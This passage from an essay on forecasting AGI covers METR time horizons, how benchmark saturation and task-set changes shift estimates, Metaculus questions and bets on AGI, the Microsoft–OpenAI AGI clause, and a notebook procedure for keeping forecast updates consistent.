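| Required success rate | Time horizon | Wait until it reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
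| 50% | 12 hours | None |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 13 months |
| 90% | About 18 minutes | 21 months |
| 99% | About 19 seconds | 45 months |

The last row is very rough, since the curve may not hold that far from 50%. But the table shows that a stricter standard delays the forecast by a limited amount. Someone who raises the reliability they require of AGI from 50% to 99% adds almost four years.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

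Cotra, who now works at METR, also warned that the test was nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the two ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart. The interval was so wide because leading models could by then reliably complete all but about a dozen of the tasks, and METR needs failures to tell how far a model's ability extends.

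*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much missing failures on long tasks can affect an estimate. It estimates the length of task that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The available tests, which included few long tasks, gave an estimate of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

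Once a model passes nearly every test in a benchmark, the few it fails no longer show that AGI is far away, but they don't show that it is close either, because nobody has tested the model on harder tasks. Adding such tasks is expensive. Having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Changing the set of tasks can also change the estimates for earlier models. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models imply faster progress, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The revision therefore shortened the timeline even though it devalued older results. A 12-hour horizon would grow to a working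 year of 2,000 hours in 1.8 years at the new rate, compared with 2.2 at the old one.

Even the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counts every doubling as an equal step would have overestimated progress between 3 and 30 minutes.

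In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and warned that AI's abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A time horizon from software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do work that can't be checked automatically.

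Extrapolation also fails if the pace of progress changes. METR had earlier suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside forecasters therefore can't check how much to shorten their own doubling times.

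### Questions, bets and a contract

A forecaster can also fix a finish line and wait. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when somebody would publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande
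- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

A specialised machine like Deep Blue can't qualify because one system must do all four tasks. The wording is also fixed, so nobody can drop the Winograd schemas from the list just because language models have solved them.

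The question was still open in 2025, although language models had by then passed a three-party Turing test and scored nearly 90% on WinoGrande. Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with intelligence. The Loebner contest ended in 2020, developers rarely disclose how many SAT papers a model was trained on, and no leading laboratory has much reason to spend time on a video game from 1984. When a question like this stays open because nobody runs the test, anyone who treats it as a measure of the distance to AGI will think AI is further behind than it is.

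Bets give someone a reason to test a prediction. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Three months later he announced that he had won, but withdrew the claim after readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions. He won in 2025 with pictures from a newer OpenAI model. The written terms kept Alexander from claiming credit too early and would also have kept his opponent from demanding better pictures at the end, but they couldn't prevent arguments about whether a picture matched its description.

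Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks that are the subject of a bet running until the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. AGI Society notes that Marcus referred to these criteria when he rejected Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester says he abandoned *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-wrote, for ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. But the requirements come from his bet with Brundage in late 2024, and the definition didn't appear until October 2025. The charge does point to a weakness in fixing criteria in advance, since a person who has endorsed two standards can wait for the result and then cite whichever suits them.

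In August 2025, Forrester published its own AGI criteria, which include a first stage where a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester says that GPT-6 Astra has reached this stage. Forrester kept to its criteria, but such a system is far from matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Forrester also says this stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, though its own forecast had been 2026 to 2030.

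The AGI criterion with the most money at stake was in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under the original terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The two companies later reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. In October 2025 the companies gave an expert panel the job of deciding whether AGI had arrived. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 they had replaced the AGI condition with a fixed term.

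The clause lapsed without anyone having to decide whether AGI existed. A fixed date is much easier to enforce, and the parties had billions of dollars at stake in avoiding a dispute. Forecasters can treat the end of the clause as evidence about contracts, but it isn't evidence about how close AGI is.

### Benchmark scores have no natural unit

All these remedies face an objection to the idea of measuring the distance to AGI. Suppose a mathematics test has 100 problems, and 60 of them require the same technique. A model that learns the technique could go from 20% to 80% in a month, which would look like a breakthrough. If only 10 of the 100 problems required it, the same advance would add 10 points. The size of the jump depends on which problems the test's designers chose, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI is halfway to doing mathematics as well as people.

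Combining many benchmarks may not help, because designers tend to write the same few kinds of tests and want ones that separate current models. If 20 benchmarks have similar flaws, their agreement might be no stronger evidence than agreement among three independent ones. The 57% score in *A Definition of AGI* has the same problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give speed the same weight as reasoning. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's executives gave incompatible answers about their progress towards AGI. One answer was "80%", but it's unclear what that could mean without a unit.

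This objection to Hanson's formula is sound when the fraction comes from benchmark scores. It also applies to any claim that devaluation has added a particular number of years to a forecast, because calculating that number requires knowing how much of the distance to AGI each test represented.

But a forecaster can correct for devaluation without measuring the fraction of the distance to AGI already covered. The likelihood ratios in the previous section require only probabilities, not a unit of progress. Those probabilities are subjective, but a forecaster who writes them down can later check whether events they called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. There is no such check for a claim that AI is 57% of the way to AGI.

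A scale is also somewhat more credible if it predicts results that weren't used to build it. Ho and colleagues tested how well their ability scores predicted METR's time horizons. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. Stitching benchmarks together therefore seems to remove some of the quirks of particular tests, but it can't remove a gap that all the tests share. Both the ability scores and the time horizons come mostly from tasks with answers that are easy to check.

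A reasonable compromise is to use scores to rank models and detect changes of pace, and to state forecasts as dates for particular achievements. Apparent changes of pace also need care, because when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

### A procedure for a forecaster

A forecaster can put these lessons into practice with a notebook:

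1. Choose a definition of AGI and write down an expected date. For each important test, write down the chance that AI will pass it by a certain time and how far a pass or a failure would move the date.
2. When the result comes in, move the date by that amount, unless there is a specific reason to change it, such as leaked questions or a narrow method. Write the reason down.
3. Go through the unsolved tests and ask whether the same reason applies to them. If it does, reduce their weight as well.
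4. Compare past forecasts with what happened, including the tests that AI was expected to pass and didn't.

The numbers in the first step have to be consistent with each other. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in four months while an AI ran it by itself, falling behind on the rent and carelessly granting staff leave. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2036 on average and gives a 25% chance that an AI will run such a shop at a profit throughout 2027. If a success would move her estimate three years earlier, to 2033, then a failure must move it one year later, to 2037. A quarter of three years equals three-quarters of one year, so her average before the result stays at 2036. If she would move the estimate to 2033 after a success but leave it unchanged after a failure, her current estimate is later than her own numbers imply.

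Now suppose the shop makes a profit, but she learns that its owner chose the stock and corrected the AI's mistakes. That is a good reason to give the success less credit, so she counts it as one year instead of three, and her date becomes 2035. She then looks at the other tests in her notebook. One of them, whether an AI can run a biology laboratory for a year, also allows a person to step in, so she should cut its weight by two-thirds as well or tighten its rules before anyone attempts it. Another test forbids human help, so its weight can stay the same.

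The fourth step guards against overcorrection. Someone who has read about all the successes that people dismissed may start to give every new result full credit, even those that deserve less. If AI has passed the tests in the notebook early about as often as late, the forecaster has no bias to correct. If nearly all the passes came early, as Cotra found with her software forecasts, moving the remaining dates earlier makes sense.

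A forecaster who shortens her timelines to correct for the devaluation of old benchmarks should do so only once. A forecast based on METR's recent doubling times already derives its rate of progress from measurements rather than opinions about the value of chess or the Turing test. Subtracting more years because people undervalue old benchmarks would correct an error that the forecast doesn't contain.
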